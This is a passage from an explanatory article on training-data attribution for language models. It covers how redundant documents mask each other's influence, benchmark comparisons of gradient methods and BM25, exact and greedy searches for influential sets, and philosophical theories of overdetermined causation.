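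Images and news articles differ in many ways, so Liu and colleagues also trained the same small language model, GPT-2, on the same news texts for two different tasks, sorting the texts into categories and predicting the next token. When paraphrases of a text were already in the training data, the AUC for detecting the text itself was 0.53 for sorting and 1.00 for prediction. They explain that a classifier gains little from a record once it has learned the label from similar ones, while a language model can keep lowering its loss on a text's exact wording each time it trains on that text.

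This fits the condition from the previous section, that masking becomes severe once v levels off. It also suggests that the GPT-Neo experiment, where a third of self-influence remained, may understate masking for factual questions. The name of Doss's hometown is a short answer that a model can learn from many different documents, so it is more like a category label than the exact wording of one page. If that comparison holds, credit for the fact would shrink faster with each added document than credit for the wording. None of these experiments tested that directly.

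Near-duplicates can also lead to credit for a document that the model never saw. Liu and colleagues set a detection threshold that should wrongly flag 1 percent of articles absent from the training data. When the training data contained near-duplicates of an absent article, the test flagged that article 99.7 percent of the time. A publisher who used such a test to show that a developer trained on its page might be detecting another site's copy.

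### The ratio of first to second influence

Near-duplicates lower a record's self-influence, but they are visible in the rest of the influence matrix. In the GPT-Neo experiment, the largest influence on a unique record was on average nine times the second largest. For a record with near-duplicates, the ratio was only 1.3, because the other versions helped the model predict the record almost as much as the record itself did. Meeus and colleagues plotted one record whose five largest influences came from itself and its four near-duplicates.

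They then tried the ratio on CIFAR-10, where they had planted no duplicates. They trained 1,000 image classifiers using a pool of 20,000 images and looked for the lowest ratios among images with above-median self-influence. The image with the lowest ratio had a self-influence of 0.6680, and another image had an influence of 0.6681 on it. The two looked like near-duplicates. The same was true of the five images with the next lowest ratios.

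Six correct pairs show that a low ratio can expose natural near-duplicates, but not how many it misses. Restricting the search to images with above-median self-influence makes sense, since the ratio of two tiny, noisy numbers can be close to 1 by chance. But an image with dozens of copies may well have below-median self-influence, and the search would then skip it. Computing the ratio also requires the influence of every training example on the target, which took 1,000 training runs here. For large models, analysts have to estimate those influences from gradients instead, and these estimates have their own retrieval failures.

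## Do attribution methods still find the right documents when a fact is repeated?

A near-zero attribution score for a Doss document may be correct, because the other nine documents mask its effect. But most attribution methods estimate a document's effect from gradients, without retraining a model to check, and the estimate can miss even the only document that states a fact.

Both failures push relevant documents down the ranking, so researchers can't tell from a poor ranking alone which one occurred. They can test the method on facts that appear in a single document, where masking is impossible. They can also change how the method computes its scores without changing the trained model. If the missing documents then rise to the top, the gradients contained the necessary information and the original scoring used it poorly.

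### The CATT benchmark

Yu and colleagues ran both tests with their Controlled Attribution Benchmark (CATT). They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, an open language model with 4 billion parameters, on 50 invented facts, with 1 to 50 documents per fact. In the main task, each fact links a made-up function name to one fixed output. Another model wrote the documents in seven genres, from unit tests to cheat sheets, so they restate the facts in different ways instead of duplicating the same text. The test queries use a sentence pattern that appears in none of these documents. For each setting, the researchers trained three models that differed only in the order of the data.

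The methods compared include EK-FAC, an influence function with a compact approximation of the Hessian. TRAK treats the trained network as linear and uses a random projection to compress each gradient to a few thousand numbers. Grad-Dot takes the dot product of the query's gradient and the document's, ignoring curvature. BM25, a standard search formula, does not use the model. It ranks documents by the words they share with the query, giving the most weight to rare words.

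If a fact has N documents, recall is the fraction of them that a method places in its top N.

| Documents per fact | TRAK | EK-FAC | Grad-Dot | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.53 | 0.74 | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.12 | 1.00 |
| 30 | 0.08 | 0.37 | 0.09 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 0.07 | 0.45 | 0.11 | 1.00 |

Grad-Dot already fails in the first row, where each fact has only one document and nothing can mask it, so the failure must come from the estimator.

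The decline of TRAK and EK-FAC is harder to interpret because redundancy isn't the only thing that changes from row to row. The number of documents to find also grows, from one among 50 to 50 among 2,500. But the proportion stays the same, so a random ranking would score 0.02 in every row, and a method that separated supporting documents from the rest equally well throughout would keep roughly the same recall. The model was also trained on each document fewer times as the number of documents grew, from 200 times for a lone document to four times for each of 50, because every run had about 1,000 steps.

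Yu and colleagues also added one distractor for each supporting document, a single line that follows the query's sentence pattern and gives the same output for a different function. With distractors, recall was 0.01 or less at every N for TRAK and between 0.01 and 0.18 for EK-FAC. BM25 still scored 0.89 at N = 50. In a second task, where the models learned rules for sending objects to one of two queues, no gradient method exceeded 0.32 and BM25 scored 1.00.

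BM25 could easily match the right documents because each function name is a unique string that appears in the query and in every supporting document. Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026), in *DataDignity*, argue that shared rare names make text matching look better at attribution than it is. They trained nine models on 3,537 invented encyclopedia articles, then asked the models about the articles, often in disguised or indirect wording. They also added decoy articles on the same topics that lacked the answers. They tested eleven text-matching and embedding methods, not including BM25, and the best one found a correct source in its top ten for an average of 37.3 percent of queries.

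Gradients also depend heavily on the form of a text, which may be part of why the distractors did so much damage. In *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) rewrote questions from five benchmarks in seven answer formats, such as true/false, multiple choice and JSON, and compared the gradients in eight models. After a correction for noise, gradients from different benchmarks had a cosine similarity near 0.4 when the answer formats were similar, while gradients from the same benchmark had a similarity of about zero when the formats were very different. They studied short answers in fine-tuning data, so the result may not carry over to whole web pages. If it does, an interview that mentions Doss's birthplace could score below a sentence about someone else's birthplace that is worded like the query.

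### Confident tokens and diluted scores

Yu and colleagues attribute many of the misses to the loss. If the model gives a token probability p, its cross-entropy, the usual training loss, is −log p. The researchers compare this with the negative log-odds, −log(p/(1 − p)). The derivatives of the two with respect to p are −1/p and −1/(p(1 − p)), so

∇(cross-entropy) = (1 − p) · ∇(negative log-odds)

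The two gradients point in the same direction, but the cross-entropy gradient shrinks to zero as p approaches 1. Suppose the model predicts Doss's hometown with p = 0.99 and an incidental word in the same document with p = 0.2. Cross-entropy then multiplies the hometown's gradient by 0.01 and the incidental word's by 0.8. The token that states the fact can therefore get almost no weight because the model has learned the fact so well.

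The standard score also averages over the whole document. A CATT document has about 240 tokens, of which only a few state the fact, so the rest dilute whatever signal remains. Yu and colleagues therefore compute the document's gradients from the log-odds and average only the ten highest token scores. For six methods that originally used cross-entropy, these two changes together raised average recall across all tasks and settings by 35 to 72 percentage points. In the main task, Grad-Dot and EK-FAC reached a recall of at least 0.98 at every N, with or without distractors, and because the models were unchanged, the supporting documents must already have been detectable.

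Without distractors, switching to log-odds alone raised Grad-Dot's average recall from 0.07 to 0.99, while token selection alone raised it only to 0.12. With distractors, log-odds alone gave a recall of just 0.05, and both changes together gave 0.99. A distractor has only about 12 tokens, so averaging dilutes its score far less than a supporting document's. Dilution therefore does the most harm when documents differ greatly in length. The rule-learning task remained difficult even with both changes, and EK-FAC, the best gradient method there, reached 0.55. The best number of tokens to keep also varied by task, and outside a benchmark there are no known correct documents to help choose it.

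Neither confidence nor dilution fully explains why recall fell as documents were added. Supporting documents were about the same length at every N, so averaging diluted them equally. The loss also doesn't explain the steep drop in TRAK's recall. TRAK already computes gradients from the log-odds, then multiplies each document's score by one minus its average token probability. Removing that factor left recall at 0.07 with 50 documents per fact, while widening TRAK's projection from 4,000 to 126,976 numbers raised it to 0.51.

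*Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (Tong, Zou and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of this, in which a narrow projection can badly distort the exact ranking and shrinks the gap between related and unrelated examples, although very strong influences still stand out from weak ones. The main proofs assume more training examples than parameters. But CATT has 130 million trained parameters and at most a few thousand documents, so the theory can only suggest why width mattered. It does not cover the decline of EK-FAC, which uses no projection.

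The log-odds correction also changes what a score means. It drops the factor 1 − p, which corresponds to the residual in the ridge example. Without the residual, each of the ten copies would score 1/11, and the scores would sum to exactly the group effect, though nothing guarantees such a match in a neural network. In the ridge example, the actual effect of removing one copy is only a tenth of its corrected score. Dropping the factor makes redundant documents easier to find, but the score no longer reflects how little the model would lose without any one of them.

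### Does repetition push p toward 1?

CATT does not test whether repeating a fact hides its documents by making the model more confident. In every run without distractors, the model was trained on each fact about 200 times, whether through one document used 200 times or 50 documents used four times each. Adding documents therefore changed how varied the wording was, but not how often the fact was repeated. The training loss also ended higher with more documents, so the models were on average less confident about the text.

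The link between repeated facts and vanishing gradients is an inference, but it is plausible because Wei and colleagues found that memorization increased with the number of copies. If the ten Doss documents teach the model Doss's hometown, p will be close to 1 for all ten mentions by the end of training. An influence function computed on the final model would then give every mention almost no weight, including whichever one the model learned from first.

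A model that already knows a fact before fine-tuning has almost no gradient on it, so fine-tuning leaves little for an attribution method to detect. Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues call this problem saturation in *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (2022). To avoid it, they fine-tuned a model on invented facts, each with 62 supporting examples. They tested TracIn, which adds up gradient products from several points in training. Of the ten examples TracIn ranked highest for each query, 99.5 percent were correct, compared with 52 percent for BM25.

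So a gradient method does not fail just because many examples support a fact. But this test was easier than CATT. TracIn ranked only a few hundred candidates per query and had to find only ten of the 62. The loss also covered just the missing names, not the whole text, so there was little other text to dilute the signal.

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) provide some evidence from pretraining in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 160 billion tokens and scored all 365 million passages with their own gradient method, TrackStar. For facts whose two names occurred together in 100 to 1,000 passages, close to 40 percent of the top-ranked passages stated the fact. That share was lower for facts with 10,000 or more such passages. They suggest that saturation may be the reason but did not test this. Some of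 the most frequent "facts" were also faulty queries, such as one asking which country "City" is in.

### Documents that state a fact and documents that support it

Recall measures how well a method finds documents that state a fact, but other documents may affect the model's answer more. Yu and colleagues checked this by retraining on FTRACE-TREX, a data set that Akyürek and colleagues built from Wikipedia abstracts, with labels for the facts each sentence states. They chose 50 facts that a small language model had learned in fine-tuning. From the 1.56 million training examples, they removed the 11,522 that a method ranked highest for those facts, then fine-tuned the model again from the same starting point. A larger drop in accuracy means the method found examples the model depended on.

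| Examples removed | Drop in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| TRAK, original | 8 |
| TRAK with log-odds | 40 |
| EK-FAC, original | 30 |
| EK-FAC with log-odds | 44 |
| BM25 | 15 |
| All examples labeled as stating the facts | 9 |

The log-odds correction also helped on real facts, although selecting the top tokens made little further difference. The improvement fits the ridge calculation, in which the corrected scores track the effect of removing a whole group.

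The last row is more surprising. Models retrained on the full data answered 86 percent of the 50 questions correctly, and removing every example labeled as stating the facts lowered accuracy by only 9 points, so the model must have had other support for its answers. Akyürek and colleagues point out that a similar model was pretrained on all of Wikipedia, and that a correct answer can be "close to the surface" even when the model gets the question wrong. A small effect from related examples may then be enough to produce the correct answer. The examples that TRAK picked with log-odds included only 24 percent of the labeled ones, and removing TRAK's picks also lowered accuracy on other facts of the same kind by about 12 points. Some of these picks apparently taught the model how to answer that kind of question rather than the particular fact.

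Chang and colleagues found a similar split. When they searched 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, BM25 returned a sentence stating the fact in its top ten results for 77 percent of queries, compared with 50 percent for TrackStar. They then trained the finished model for one more step on a retrieved sentence. On average, this raised the probability of the right answer by 0.90 percent for sentences from TrackStar and 0.41 percent for sentences from BM25. The test is not very informative about thoroughly learned facts, because their probability has almost no room to rise.

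Sindlinger and colleagues found evidence that gradient methods can skip the sentences that state a fact even when those sentences matter. They trained one model on Wikipedia and another on the same text without the sentences that mention both names in a fact, such as Paris and France, and without many of the sentences that mention only one. The first model learned roughly 660 of the facts they tested, and the second did not learn 261 of these. For those 261, the removed sentences clearly mattered as a group. Yet only 19 percent of the sentences that one influence method ranked highest mentioned both names, while 66 percent mentioned only one. Some single-name sentences may have helped too, but the method still missed many of the sentences most likely to teach the fact.

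Finding all ten Doss documents would not settle how much credit each deserves. On CATT, Grad-Dot and EK-FAC both found nearly every supporting document after the correction, but their scores respond differently to added copies. Grad-Dot ignores curvature, so with the parameters held fixed, each of ten identical copies scores as much as a single copy would, and their total is ten times as large. A method that accounts for curvature lowers each copy's score as the number of copies grows, as in the ridge example. The two methods can therefore rank the same documents at the top but imply very different payments to a publisher that posts ten copies of one page.

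## How can a group be found when none of its members stands out?

A ranking of single documents can't reveal a group whose members have no effect individually. To find such a group by its effect, an analyst has to search over sets. *Finding Most Influential Sets* defines the most influential set of size k as the k training examples that change the model's behavior most when removed together.

Checking every possible set of examples is impractical even for a small dataset. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 examples out of 100, and at a microsecond each, checking them all would take roughly 200 days. Sets of 11 would take four and a half years. Each check would take much longer for a language model, because it requires a training run.

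The analyst also has to choose k, and redundancy makes this choice important. Removing eight of the ten Doss documents lowers v by 0.05, removing nine lowers it by 0.25, and removing all ten lowers it by 0.93. A search with k = 8 could therefore easily return eight documents from outside this group.

### Why ranking and greedy removal fail

The simplest shortcut is to measure each example's effect on its own and take the k examples with the largest effects, but this misses masked groups, whose members have small individual effects. Greedy removal, which Welsch and Kuh suggested, is more careful. It removes the example with the largest effect, refits the model, and repeats. But it makes its first choice while every group is still masked, and it never puts an example back.

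*Finding Most Influential Sets* illustrates the failure with a line fitted to five points, where the task is to find the best three to remove. Greedy removal takes point A first because it has the largest single effect. The best set is the three leftmost points, which do not include A. Each has a smaller effect than A when removed alone, but removing all three makes the line flat. Once greedy removal has taken A, it can no longer reach this set.

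This can also happen with exact copies. Suppose we fit a line through the origin, y = βx, to six points: two copies of (2, 2), a point A at (1, 2), and three points at (1, 0). The slope is 10/12, or 0.833, and we want to lower it as much as possible by removing two points.

| Points removed | New slope | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.727 | 0.106 |
| One copy | 0.750 | 0.083 |
| A and one copy | 0.571 | 0.262 |
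| Both copies | 0.500 | 0.333 |

Ranking and greedy removal each select A and one copy, although removing both copies lowers the slope more. Hu and colleagues describe this as amplification, where a group's effect exceeds the sum of its members' effects.

They also describe the opposite problem, cancellation, in which removing a set has less effect than removing only part of it. Removing either of two examples alone might raise a prediction, while removing both raises it less than removing just one. This can happen when removing the first point moves the fitted line past the second. The second point's error then changes sign, and that point pulls the prediction the other way.

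Greedy removal can handle cancellation because it remeasures the second point after removing the first. Hu and colleagues prove that, in their setting, it finds the best pair under cancellation as long as that pair includes the example with the largest single effect. They also show that it can fail under amplification, the problem that redundant documents cause, because its first choice may already be wrong.

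### An exact search for regression

For a line with one coefficient, *Finding Most Influential Sets* gives an exact formula for the effect of removing any set S:

β − β₋ₛ = (sum of x·r over the points in S) / (sum of x² over the points not in S)

Here β₋ₛ is the slope without S, and r is a point's residual in the original fit. The numerator is the removed score, which measures how strongly the removed points pulled on the slope. The denominator is the remaining curvature, which measures how firmly the other points hold the slope. In the six-point example, each copy has a score of 0.667. Removing one copy leaves a curvature of 8, so the slope drops by 0.083. Removing both doubles the score and halves the remaining curvature to 4, so the slope drops four times as much.

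The scores add up, so amplification comes entirely from the denominator, which is the curvature that remains after removal. In the earlier ridge example, where the penalty adds 1 to the curvature, removing all ten copies instead of one multiplies the score by ten and divides the remaining curvature by ten, which gives the factor of 100.

An influence function ranks points by their scores alone. The exact algorithm also gives each point a bonus for its curvature, and works out how large the bonus should be:

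1. Start with a guess of η = 0 for the largest achievable effect.
2. Give each point the value x·r + η·x², and select the k points with the highest values.
3. Use the formula to compute the actual effect of removing these points, and make this the new η.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the selected set stops changing.

In the six-point example, the first round selects A and one copy, with an effect of 0.262. In the second round, A's value is 1.43 and each copy's is 1.71, so the algorithm selects both copies, with an effect of 0.333. The third round selects the same two points, and the search ends.

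The result is optimal because a set has an effect larger than η exactly when its removed score exceeds η times the remaining curvature. The difference between these two quantities is the sum of the values in step 2, minus a constant. Picking the k highest values therefore maximizes the difference, and if that set's effect does not exceed η, no set's effect does. Selecting 100,000 points out of a million took under 200 milliseconds. On simulated data sets small enough for brute force, the algorithm always found the best set.

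The method requires the effect to be a ratio of two sums. This covers a single regression coefficient, including one adjusted for other variables beforehand, and predictions proportional to it, but not a neural network's answer to a question. The closest application in the paper predicts the similarity of sentence pairs from one number, the cosine similarity of their embeddings. For two nearly identical headlines, removing 2,545 of the 5,749 training pairs raised the fitted score from 0.81 to above 1, the top of the scale. But the embedding model stays fixed, so the search does not examine the documents from which it learned to recognize similar sentences.

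### How often does greedy removal go wrong?

On real data, greedy removal often does well. Huang and colleagues tested whether several methods could detect that dropping at most 1 percent of a data set would reverse the sign of a regression coefficient. In one test, 1,000 points followed a downward trend, but ten distant points tilted the fitted line upward. Methods that add up single effects selected a mixture of distant and ordinary points and missed the reversal. Greedy removal selected all ten distant points and no others. It also passed every other test, and the researchers could not find a realistic data set on which greedy removal with exact single effects failed.

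*Finding Most Influential Sets* compares greedy removal with the exact search on seven trials of microcredit (small loans to poor households). The greedy sets often had nearly the largest possible effect, even when their members differed from those of the best set. In a trial from Mongolia, however, greedy removal made a bad choice when searching for the largest decrease in the estimated benefit, and its later choices never made up for it.

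These findings are compatible because Huang and colleagues only asked whether a small set could reverse a conclusion, and the second-best set can often do that too. But it is a poor substitute for the best set when the goal is to credit documents, because it may contain the wrong ones.

Greedy removal also takes a lot of computation in neural networks, because the network must be retrained after every removal. Hu and colleagues tried an approximate version on a small network that classifies handwritten digits, averaging over five models to reduce chance variation. At every set size they tested, it found a more influential set than a one-time ranking did. But each removal must have a measurable effect to guide the next one. Removing the first Doss document changes nothing, so chance differences between training runs would determine which document is removed first.

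### Removing whole clusters

An analyst can group similar documents into clusters and retrain the model once per suspected cluster, leaving that cluster out. This avoids searching over sets and choosing k, but the analyst must pick a similarity measure and a cutoff before knowing which documents the model treats as interchangeable. *Finding Most Influential Sets* proposes restricting the exact search to whole clusters but leaves this to future work.

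Drawing the group too narrowly hides the effect. If a text-matching tool puts the seven verbatim and lightly edited copies of the Doss note in one cluster and each of the three restatements in its own, removing the cluster of seven lowers v by at most 0.05, because the three restatements remain. Removing any one restatement changes v even less. The four clusters together would get almost none of the credit for the 0.93 that the ten documents cause. Even a group that left out only the French encyclopedia entry would have a measured effect of just 0.25.

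Defining the group by content helps, but may not be enough. Sindlinger and colleagues trained a model without the sentences linking the two names in each fact, and it still learned most of the facts.

If a group is too wide, documents that had no effect get credit. For example, a text-matching tool might group all the Wikipedia articles on French communes. Removing the group would destroy the model's knowledge of one particular commune, so every article would appear to have contributed to that knowledge. Any scheme that pays by group would then pay for all of them.

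Further training runs can reveal some of these errors. If a model trained without the cluster still gives the answer, the cluster probably missed some of the documents that support it. If removing a smaller core has the same effect as removing the whole cluster, the other documents in the cluster added little.

### Scoring a set by the information lost

Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, score sets without retraining. They ask how much more uncertain the model's output for a query would be without the set. To answer this, they approximate the trained network with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives every prediction a variance. It treats two examples as related if their gradients are similar. The information lost by removing S is then

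½ · log(variance without S / variance with all the data)

Suppose ten training examples are exact copies of the query, and the noise and the initial uncertainty both have a variance of 1. The variance at the query is 1/11 with all ten copies, 1/10 with nine, and 1 with none. Removing one copy loses 0.048 nats of information, and removing all ten loses 1.20. The losses from removing each copy alone add up to 40 percent of the loss from removing all ten, compared with 10 percent for the predictions in ridge regression. Masking is milder here because the logarithm of the variance has no lower bound, so each new copy still adds some information.

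Finding the set S with the largest loss is still a search problem, and greedy selection isn't guaranteed to come close to the best set. Tailor and colleagues therefore also propose using information gain instead, which measures how much uncertainty would be removed by training the model only on S. Because information gain has diminishing returns, greedy selection is guaranteed to reach at least 63 percent of the best possible score.

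But diminishing returns are a drawback when the goal is to list every copy. In the same example, the first copy adds 0.35 nats, the second 0.20 and the tenth 0.048, so a less relevant document could outrank the later copies. This discount depends on the assumed noise. With very high noise, both scores approach a sum of squared similarities to the query, and copies no longer reduce each other's scores. The researchers tune the noise level for performance on held-out data, and that choice also determines how much the method discounts copies.

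They tested the methods on planted groups of redundant images. In each class of CIFAR-10, they stamped a small pattern on 50 training images and gave those images the wrong label, so that the network learned to misclassify any image with the pattern. Given a stamped test image, each method then had to retrieve the 50 training images responsible for the error.

| Method | Share of the 50 images in its top 50 |
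|---|---|
| Information loss | 1.000 |
| Similarity of the network's internal features | 0.985 |
| Information gain | 0.974 |
| EK-FAC | 0.058 |
| TRAK | 0.009 |

Information loss worked almost perfectly, but comparing images one at a time by their internal features worked nearly as well. The test therefore does not show that finding the group required scoring images in sets. The information methods also use gradients of the network's output instead of its loss, so they avoid vanishing gradients. This may explain much of their lead over EK-FAC and TRAK.

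A second test removed the selected examples and retrained the network. On two image data sets, removing the examples selected by Tailor and colleagues' methods changed more predictions than removing those selected by other methods, though TRAK came close on CIFAR-10. On a text task, EK-FAC did better for small sets. The analyst has to choose the set size in advance. The score ignores labels, so it doesn't show whether a set supports an answer or opposes it.

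### Measuring density instead of naming a set

When thousands of documents support a behavior, a list of names may be of little use. Kirchenbauer, Honke and colleagues (2024), in *LMD3*, drop the assumption that the relevant set is small, and measure how densely the training data covers the area around a query. They embed the query and the training texts, then compute

density(q) = (1/n) · sum of K(x, q) over all n training texts x

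The kernel K is large for texts close to the query and shrinks with distance, at a rate set by a parameter called the bandwidth. Ten exact copies contribute ten times as much as one, so copies cannot mask each other. But the calculation doesn't use the trained model, so density alone can't show whether the model learned anything from the copies.

To test the connection, Kirchenbauer and colleagues leaked 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, into the fine-tuning data of a 7-billion-parameter model. They varied how many paraphrases of each question they included and whether they added an exact copy. Paraphrases raised accuracy on the leaked questions, and exact copies raised it further. Density also rose and reliably predicted accuracy. Because they chose which questions to leak, the leaks must have caused the gain.

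The results for pretraining data were weaker. The researchers split a deduplicated corpus into about 3.5 billion short segments and examined a model trained on it. On segments from the corpus, the model predicted text better where the nearest 1,000 neighbors were denser. Density measured against a random sample of the corpus showed a slight opposite trend. In the combined estimate, the random sample completely outweighed the nearest neighbors, which are a tiny fraction of the corpus. For MMLU questions, the combined density did not predict how well the model predicted the question, and only slightly predicted how well it predicted the answer.

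This approach requires access to the whole training corpus and a choice of embedding model, segment length and bandwidth. The bandwidth works like a soft cluster boundary. The density misses restatements of the Doss note if the bandwidth is too narrow, and includes sentences about other people's birthplaces if it is too wide. The result is one number for the query, so it can't be used to divide credit among ten publishers.

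### Is influence sparse?

In *STRIDE*, Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues (2026) assume the opposite, that only a few training examples matter for any one prediction. They assign each training example to 10 of 1,000 overlapping subsets. For each subset, they train a small add-on that adjusts the finished model's outputs to imitate training on that subset. They then measure how much each add-on changes the loss on a query, and look for example scores that add up, within each subset, to the measured change. With up to 11.4 million examples and only 1,000 measurements, countless sets of scores would fit, so they favor solutions in which nearly all scores are zero.

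Redundancy causes two problems for this approach. Like influence functions, the method assumes that scores add up, which fails for the Doss documents. It also needs more subsets as the number of relevant documents grows. In theory, the number required is proportional to k·log(n/k), where n is the number of training examples and k is the number that matter. With 11.4 million examples and k = 50, this expression is about 617, so Dagli and colleagues consider 1,000 subsets enough. For a fact repeated in 1,000 documents it is about 9,300, and for 10,000 documents about 70,000. By this estimate, 1,000 subsets are enough for a fact repeated in ten documents but too few for the facts that appear most often in a corpus.

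The evidence for sparsity is also partly circular, because the solver penalizes nonzero scores. The researchers set the penalty at 80 percent of the level that would make every score zero, and in four pretrained models, the median number of examples with nonzero scores was between 53 and 56. The concentration they report for image classifiers likewise comes from scores the method itself produced. In fine-tuned language models, however, about a third or more of all training examples had nonzero scores.

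Dagli and colleagues checked their scores for the pretrained models against models retrained on random subsets of the data. Predicted and actual effects had a rank correlation of 0.16 to 0.18, higher than for any competing method they tested. But this comparison is a weak test for redundant groups, because each retraining kept about 30 percent of the data, so only about 3 percent of the subsets would lack all ten Doss documents. Hu and colleagues also criticize this kind of test because it makes predictions by adding up individual scores, so it may favor methods that also assume effects add up over methods that describe the data better.

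In one *STRIDE* experiment, the researchers fine-tuned a small language model on web text that included problems from a mathematics benchmark, each copied 100 times. The model solved 82 to 90 percent of the leaked problems, but about 10 to 12 percent of the others. For each leaked problem, the researchers checked whether its training copy was among the 100 highest or 100 lowest scores. *STRIDE* found the copy for 33 percent of the problems, and a gradient method called LoGRA found it for 62 percent. The figure for *STRIDE* is generous, because its lowest scores are exact zeros, so a copy that received no credit could still count as found. The experiment did not include problems leaked only once, so it can't show how much of the difficulty came from repetition.

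A text-embedding model found the leaked copy for 92 percent of the problems. It did about equally well whether or not the language model had memorized the problem, so it was detecting matching text rather than the copy's effect on the language model.

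## Is each copy a cause when any one would have been enough?

An analyst who has found all ten Doss documents still has to decide whether each one caused the model's answer. Philosophers have argued about the same problem using simpler examples. Suppose two vandals throw rocks that hit a window at the same moment, and either rock alone would have shattered it. Did each throw cause the window to shatter, or did only the two together?

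Schaffer (2003), in *Overdetermining Causes*, takes his terms for such cases from the philosopher David Lewis. Redundant causation occurs when several events happen and each of them, without the others, would have caused the same effect. If the events are causally on a par, this is overdetermination. If only one of them actually causes the effect, it is preemption. In the standard example of preemption, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock shatters it before Billy's equally accurate rock arrives. The first copy in training may likewise leave the model nothing to learn from later copies, but this section assumes for now that all the copies are on a par.

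The earlier all-or-nothing case, in which any one of n copies is enough for v = 1, makes it easy to compare theories of causation. Suppose the corpus also contains a soup recipe, which has no effect on v. A theory should at least distinguish the copies from the recipe. The philosophers discussed here wrote about rocks, poison and votes rather than training data, so applying their theories to documents is an extrapolation.

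### The counterfactual test

According to the simplest theory, which lawyers call the but-for test, one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern, 2008) traces the idea to David Hume, who wrote in 1748 that "if the first object had not been, the second never had existed."

Neither rock passes the test, because the other would still have shattered the window. The two throws together do pass, because the window would have stayed intact if neither rock had been thrown. The leave-one-out effect is a numerical version of this test, so when n is at least 2, the whole group of copies counts as a cause but no single copy does. The test therefore puts each copy in the same category as the recipe, which had nothing to do with the answer.

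One way to rescue the test is to describe the effect more precisely. Schaffer attributes this response to Martin Bunzl, who argued that overdetermination never really happens, because each rock affects exactly how the glass breaks and that exact shattering required both. Schaffer replies that the same reasoning would make a dog barking in the distance a cause of a murder, because the sound slightly changes how the murder happens. In training, the precisely described effect would be the model's exact final parameters. Every copy is then necessary, but so is the recipe, because removing it would also shift the parameters a little. A coarser effect, such as the model naming the right town, excludes the recipe but makes the copies redundant again.

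Jaegwon Kim raised a different doubt, that two rocks hitting a window at once would be an extraordinary coincidence. Schaffer answers with the example of a single large rock whose eastern and western halves would each have been enough to break the window. The halves arrive together because they are parts of the same rock. Similarly, many copies on the web are not a coincidence, because they have a common source.

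### Only together, or each on its own?

Schaffer uses "collectivism" for the view that only the two throws together cause the shattering, and "individualism" for the view that each throw is a cause. The counterfactual test implies collectivism, but Schaffer gives four arguments for individualism.

Schaffer begins with what people use causes for. Someone who knows that one rock is on its way, but not the other, can predict that the window will break and can later explain the damage by mentioning that rock. Throwing it harder would have broken the window more forcefully. A judge would also blame each vandal for the damage, not just for an attempt. Hugh Mellor, a collectivist, objected that prediction and explanation require a cause to raise the probability of its effect, which the second rock can't do when the first is already on its way. Schaffer replies that preemption refutes this requirement.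 If a vandal with a weak arm throws first and so stops a stronger vandal from throwing, the weak throw lowers the chance that the window breaks. Yet if that throw breaks the window, it is clearly the cause.

Schaffer's points about prediction and explanation apply well to documents. Anyone who knows that the corpus contains one particular copy can predict that the model will name the right town. His point about control applies less well, since rewriting one of ten copies to name another town would leave nine and wouldn't change v. That point is also hard to reconcile with his answer to Bunzl, because it depends on how forcefully the window breaks, which is the kind of detail he declined to include in the effect.

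His second argument is that a complete process connects each rock to the shattering, from the hand to the glass. Most theories of preemption use this to distinguish Suzy's throw from Billy's, whose process is cut short. If a complete process makes Suzy's throw a cause despite the backup, it should do the same for each of two simultaneous throws. This may be the strongest of the four arguments, but it applies to a document only if training on that document helped teach the model the fact.

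The third argument is a dilemma for collectivists. If neither rock causes anything by itself, it is hard to see how the two together can break a window. If each rock contributes some of the force, then each contribution was large enough to break the window alone, so it is hard to deny that each is a cause. A collectivist could answer that a rock can have the power to break a window without breaking it, as Billy's rock does. That answer leads back to the second argument, since the process distinguishes Billy's rock from the two that hit.

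The last argument concerns how the case is worded. People tend to think of nine riflemen as nine causes of a death, but of a firing squad made up of the same nine men as one cause. Schaffer says an individualist can explain this: once the squad is the topic, mentioning one member sounds like changing the subject, even if that member's shot was a cause. He finds no similar way for a collectivist to explain the intuition about the riflemen. Similarly, "one article on ten websites" and "ten articles" may prompt different judgments about the same corpus.

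Intuition alone is unlikely to settle the dispute. Hitchcock (2007), in *Prevention, Preemption, and the Principle of Sufficient Reason*, discusses two people who each put a lethal dose of poison in a victim's coffee. He reports that most people, but not all, consider each poisoning a cause of the death, while Lewis had no clear intuition about such cases. Hitchcock suspects that no single coherent concept lies behind these judgments. Collectivism also leaves open the practical question of what each party is responsible for. The legal scholar Tony Honoré pointed out that a court has to establish each person's responsibility separately unless they acted together. Ten unrelated publishers are in that position, so finding that their pages caused the answer together does not establish the responsibility of each.

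### Necessary parts of sufficient sets

J. L. Mackie proposed that a cause is an insufficient but non-redundant part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition, or INUS condition. Strevens (2007), in *Mackie Remixed*, explains the idea with a prince who breaks a jar by throwing a cannonball at it. The throw isn't enough by itself, because the jar also has to be within range and the ball must not be blocked. Together, these conditions guarantee that the jar breaks. Without the throw, the other conditions don't guarantee it, so the throw is a cause.

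Taking a condition off the list leaves open whether it is true, which is different from assuming it is false. Backups are therefore not a problem. Suppose the sultan's mother is ready to throw a second cannonball if the prince misses. The list that leaves her out still guarantees that the jar breaks, and the prince's throw is essential to that list. Strevens argues that one such list is enough for the throw to count as a cause.

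Lawyers have a close relative of this idea, the NESS test, which requires a cause to be a necessary element of a sufficient set. H. L. A. Hart and Honoré introduced it and Richard Wright developed it. For training data, with the rest of the corpus as background, document i passes if there is some set S of training documents such that

v(S) = 1 and v(S without i) = 0

Each copy passes because we can let S contain only that copy. The recipe fails because adding it to a set never changes v.

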